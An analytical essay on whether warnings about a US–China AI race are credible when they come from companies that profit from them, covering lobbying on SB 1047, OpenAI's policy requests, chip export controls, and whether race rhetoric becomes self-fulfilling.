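How much danger is worth accepting in an AI race depends on how bad it would be if the rival succeeded, and much of what the public hears about that comes from companies that sell AI, chips or military software. The day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told him in a full-page Washington Post advertisement that America must win "the AI War". Scale had already won a $249 million Pentagon deal.

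Critics raise three objections to people who say that origin matters. The profit objection is that they make money if others believe them, so their word is weak evidence. The pretext objection is that they use the claim to win policies they want for other reasons, such as fewer safety rules. The self-fulfilling objection is that talk of rivalry helps create rivalry by convincing each government that the other wants to dominate it.

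A company's accounts can show that it profits, but a pretext is harder to prove because that requires working out what the company would have asked for if China had no AI industry. The self-fulfilling effect would be just as real if every speaker were sincere and unpaid.

### How companies came to argue from China

*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, is the fullest history. It traces American fears of losing the AI race back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. One of the co-authors summarised the paper in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

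Technology companies soon used those fears to argue against regulation. In April 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the US Senate after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused data on millions of Facebook users. He warned that American companies could fall behind Chinese ones in areas such as facial recognition. According to VentureBeat, he also said that companies should get special consent for that feature, so he opposed a crackdown but not every rule. In November 2021 his company, by then called Meta, shut down its facial-recognition system anyway and deleted data on more than a billion faces. Tagging friends in photographs may never have mattered to competition with China, in which case that competition was a poor reason to go easy on the technology in 2018.

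Facebook's Sheryl Sandberg also used the argument against break-ups in 2019, when she said that nobody was going to break up China's technology companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants tighter limits on large technology companies, finds the same reasoning in debates over competition law, privacy and state support for AI.

Industry witnesses often invoked rivalry between countries in the US Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). One chief executive warned senators against adopting regulations like China's. Congress has therefore heard that it shouldn't regulate because China regulates less, and also that it shouldn't because regulating would copy China. Different people made the two arguments, but it is suspicious that opposite descriptions of China led to the same request.

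Military suppliers had the most direct interest. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His claim seems inconsistent with private investment figures, though these leave out Chinese state spending. Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, said that either America would own AI or China and Russia would. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. This money gave suppliers a motive to issue warnings, but it doesn't prove that the warnings won the contracts. An official commission had also advised the Pentagon to spend more, although it included many industry insiders and was led by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt.

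Transformer cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. That is one person's opinion, reported second-hand, and OpenAI was then a non-profit. But no evidence of such a project has come to light in the nine years since.

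### The campaign against California's safety bill

In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, launched a website saying that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

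In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) disclosed investments in nearly 100 AI developers. The firm warned that Chinese companies were catching up rapidly and called this the worst possible time for new burdens. But none of the seven main flaws it listed in the bill concerned China. They included vague wording, criminal penalties and harm to start-ups.

The letter also weakens the China argument. Andreessen Horowitz said developers could avoid the bill by leaving California, but a developer that moved to Texas would still be American. The bill might therefore have driven some jobs out of California without helping China much. The firm did mention the risk of losing developers to China, but gave no example of one that was likely to move there.

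Fortune (2024) reported that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li also opposed the bill. They had business interests in AI too. Ng runs a venture firm, and Andreessen Horowitz had backed Li's start-up. But one of the opponents' main complaints was unrelated to China. They objected that the bill regulated models instead of how people use them. Wiener and his supporters dismissed the objections as nonsense. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, saying it singled out the largest models whether or not their uses were risky. It is therefore unclear whether the China argument made any difference.

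A year later Newsom signed a milder law on safety plans and incident reports, which took effect in January 2026. American developers have kept their lead since then. This is a reason to doubt anyone who says every safety law helps China, though it doesn't prove that SB 1047's opponents were wrong, because that bill would have been more demanding.

### OpenAI's requests to the White House

OpenAI (2025) made the broadest use of the argument, in its March 2025 advice to the White House on a national AI plan. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in the document. OpenAI wanted the right to train on copyrighted material, tax credits and loans for data centres, exemptions from environmental review, and quicker approval to sell software to federal agencies. It also asked for protection from state frontier model safety laws, naming SB 1047 as an example, in return for voluntary cooperation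 with the federal government.

OpenAI's copyright argument went furthest. The company reasoned that Chinese developers would use any data they liked, so the race would be "effectively over" if American companies lost the legal right to do the same. But it also said China probably already had access to all the same data. American developers could also get it by paying, so the question was mostly who should pay. The New York Times had been suing OpenAI over copyright since December 2023, so the company needed a favourable rule whatever China did.

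Anthropic has since shown that a leading developer can afford a large copyright settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of their books. That is about eight days of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate, and Anthropic is still at the frontier. But the judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal, so nobody has yet tested what would happen if American developers lost that right.

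OpenAI had a better point about state laws, which are easier to enforce against a company in San Francisco than one in Hangzhou. If compliance were expensive, Chinese developers would gain a little. Alexander estimates that safety rules would shorten the United States' lead by only a few days, so the gain would probably be very small.

Beating China may well have been one of OpenAI's reasons. But the company would have wanted cheaper data, cheaper electricity and fewer state laws even if DeepSeek had never existed, and that establishes much of the pretext objection. This doesn't show that the policies are bad, since the usefulness of a new power line, for example, doesn't depend on the builder's motive.

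### China in the debate over federal law

Politicians now use the argument without prompting from companies. Abiri cites a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of winning against China, and Altman asked for regulation "that does not slow us down".

One of the main disputes has been whether Congress should override state AI laws. The American Edge Project, a campaign group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the AI race, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer it is an open secret in Washington that you can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, even though the ban's supporters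 had repeatedly invoked China.

Companies and investors then spent heavily on the 2026 elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign fund that can raise unlimited sums). It raised over $100 million to back candidates who favour the industry and to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two funds of its own. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger AI safeguards and controls on chip exports. Both sides could therefore tell voters that their policies would keep America ahead of China.

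The claim also came up whenever someone proposed international rules. In the spring of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists on cooperation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. In an August essay that Rendall and colleagues quote, Zuckerberg still recommended "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

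### Why Anthropic and Nvidia want opposite policies

Anthropic and Nvidia both say that America should stay ahead of China in AI, but Anthropic concludes that the government should tighten controls on chips, while Nvidia concludes that it should loosen them.

Anthropic and Nvidia each benefit from the policy they recommend. Anthropic supports tighter export controls, which deprive its Chinese competitors of computing power. Those competitors' cheap models limit what Anthropic can charge. Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China in the year to January 2025, or 13 per cent of its revenue. When the US government restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company had to write off $4.5 billion. Nvidia calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

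Official policy has also changed with the people in charge. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general concern in Washington about the misuse of advanced AI became a concern about China, which led to the chip controls of October 2022. Some of the officials behind the controls came from a research centre that had been funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. President Trump's advisers came mainly from venture capital and technology companies. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that these advisers still spoke of an AI race but allowed more chip sales, which annoyed national security experts.

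The disagreement may come from different forecasts as well as self-interest, because a person's answer on chips depends a lot on when they expect powerful AI. Anthropic expects extremely powerful AI within a few years, and if that is right, keeping chips from China now could be decisive. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea that such AI is imminent "a distraction". If he is right, the contest will last for decades, and it makes more sense to get the world used to American products. However, a chip seller and an AI developer may each find it easier to believe the forecast that is good for business.

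Both sides of the debate over chip controls have some evidence. IT Brief UK describes a supporter of controls quoting DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been his company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. He isn't neutral, because he would like the bans lifted, but he was also admitting a weakness. Nvidia and its allies reply that selling chips to China discourages it from making its own. Beijing seems to agree, since it has pressed Chinese companies to avoid some Nvidia chips. But that pressure also suggests that China will block sales when it thinks they are holding back Huawei, so selling chips can't keep China dependent for long.

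### What a motive can prove

A claim can be true even if someone profits from it. To use invented numbers, suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a new law would help China catch up. A company that dislikes the law might have a 95 per cent chance of saying it would help China if that is true, and an 80 per cent chance if it is false. Hearing the company should then raise the listener's estimate only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 54 per cent. An analyst with nothing at stake might have a 90 per cent chance of saying the same thing if it is true and a 30 per cent chance if it is false, which would raise the estimate to 75 per cent. The company's statement is weaker evidence than the analyst's, but it still makes the claim more likely.

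AI companies also know things that outsiders don't, such as how much a shortage of chips slows their research. Rendall and colleagues think some people promoting the race narrative probably believe it, while others may be inflating the threat. They compare the lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign dangers. Such groups are hard to check because the people who know the most often have the most at stake.

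One partial solution is to check whether a speaker has accepted a loss by acting on the claim. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing Chinese-controlled customers. If the figure was $500 million, it was about a tenth of the company's annualized revenue when it tightened the policy in September 2025.

The net cost is probably much smaller now. Anthropic has more demand than it can serve, so it can sell the computing power to other customers. The policy also makes it harder for Chinese companies to distill Claude, and it makes Anthropic more convincing when it asks Washington for chip controls. The refusal is therefore modest evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's public criticism of chip sales adds a little more, since Nvidia supplies it with chips and in November 2025 agreed to invest up to $10 billion in it. The dispute with the Pentagon is the best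 evidence that Anthropic will risk money for a principle, but that principle was unrelated to China.

Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner also started a hedge fund that now manages over $1.5 billion and invests mostly in energy, chips and data centres. This suggests he really expects AI to advance quickly. It is much weaker evidence of whether he fears China, because the fund can profit from an American building boom whichever country is ahead.

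By the same test, chip sellers have done little to show that they believe their argument. Freer sales to China would immediately bring Nvidia more revenue, and the company hasn't had to give up anything to recommend them. The argument could still be right, but someone other than Nvidia has to make the case for it.

### Beijing and the critics under the same test

The Chinese government also gains if other countries accept its message that AI is a shared public good, because they are then more likely to buy Chinese equipment and less likely to join an American boycott. UTS (2025), an Australian university, describes how China promotes "open cooperation" while embedding its platforms and standards in developing countries. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and suggested basing it in Shanghai.

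The Chinese government also speaks differently at home. In October 2018, according to Abiri, Xi Jinping told a study session that China must occupy the high ground in critical and core AI technologies. A government can want both to lead in a technology and to share it, as American officials say they do. But only the promise to share is meant to reassure foreigners, so speeches alone are not enough to support it.

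Chinese open-weight models provide some of that support, because foreigners can keep and use them for free. But releasing them is little sacrifice for China, because developers that are behind need a way to attract users. Beijing has not given other countries a binding vote on how it restricts exports or let foreign chatbots compete in China, either of which would show more convincingly that it means what it says.

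Critics of the race narrative also have interests. The AI Now Institute calls the supposed arms race a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them government patronage. The institute wants governments to restrain those companies, which would be easier if nobody believed in the race. Chinese state media would also benefit, since they use the same objection to argue against export controls. The careers and grants of academics who study cooperation with China depend partly on such cooperation seeming possible.

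Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which supported organisations that shaped the chip controls, gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Transformer disclosed this in an article that criticised the ideas behind those controls. If money decided its opinions, Transformer would probably have criticised those ideas less. But its editor co-wrote *When the Chips Are Down* with three others, so the article is not an independent check on that paper.

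Critics have said that supporters of regulation act out of self-interest too. Shortly before JD Vance became vice-president, Fortune (2024) reported that he suspected companies such as OpenAI of asking for rules to keep out new competitors. Opponents of SB 1047 pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, had co-founded a company that tests AI systems. He gave up his shares in it, and few of the companies warning about China have made a comparable sacrifice.

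### Whether talk of a race creates one

The objection that talk of an AI race could be self-fulfilling is older than ChatGPT. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that such talk could encourage developers to cut corners and increase the risk of conflict, even before any real race had started. ÓhÉigeartaigh developed the idea in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a 2026 book chapter, which argues that the mostly American story of a race to superintelligence could bring that race about.

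If American officials say they are racing for dominance, Chinese officials would conclude that they must prepare by spending more, becoming more secretive and trusting American offers of cooperation less. Americans would then take this behaviour as proof that they were right. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this amounts to raising the follower's enmity, which makes the leader less careful.

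There is a little direct evidence. Samm Sacks was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its action plan, which opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that this made it very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, seven years after Altman had reportedly accused China of running one.

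These examples show that the talk has influenced some people, but not that it has changed either government's plans. The effect of the talk is also hard to separate from the effect of policies. The research firm Rhodium Group describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls provoke China to look for leverage, possibly even around Taiwan, which could lead to harsher controls. China would have objected to losing its supply of chips no matter how Washington explained the decision. Talk of a race matters here mainly because it helped the controls win support. He and Heeks's review of "AI cold war" arguments similarly notes that officials increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security, and that critics fear military spending on each side justifies more on the other.

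American companies didn't start the talk of a race either. Xi's remark about the high ground came four years before the main chip controls, and China's 2017 plan came before most of the American lobbying. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage according to which the race between the two countries is largely a fiction and the real race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States. That may have been true in 2025, but changes in the technology can also make a race between countries real, and both governments would probably have taken AI more seriously in 2026 even if nobody had ever called it a race.

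The rhetoric can also change quickly. In September 2026, Fortune reported that Altman had said Trump and Xi would both win the Nobel Peace Prize if they made a deal on AI. The two governments agreed on a hotline that month, despite years of talk about winning. And if it does matter which country leads, keeping quiet about it also does harm, because voters can't judge a policy if nobody will state its main purpose. The objection is much stronger against exaggeration than against saying what the evidence supports.

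### What remains without the interested witnesses

Some claims get most of their support from people who gain from them. The claim that Beijing has been running a crash programme to build superintelligence comes mostly from American companies, officials and their advisers. Most of the people who say that safety laws or copyright fees would give China the lead would have to obey those laws or pay those fees. The idea that selling chips to China keeps it dependent comes largely from chip sellers and their allies. The Chinese government's own assurances are almost the only evidence that Chinese leadership in AI would benefit everyone equally.

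Other claims hardly depend on the word of people who benefit from them. The Chinese government publishes its rules on what models may say, and academics have measured the models' refusals. The companies selling surveillance systems abroad announced many of the deals themselves. The US government showed that it could cut foreigners off from a model when it did so in June 2026.

Estimates of the American lead are also credible, but for a different reason. American developers asking for government help benefit if the lead looks small, while the government's own testers might prefer it to look large, yet their estimates are within a few months of each other and of Epoch AI's.

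Finally, the question of how bad a world led by either country would be is about governments, and anyone can examine both governments' long records without relying on an AI company. Those records can't settle how the governments would behave with far more powerful AI, but the companies building it don't know much more about that than anyone else.
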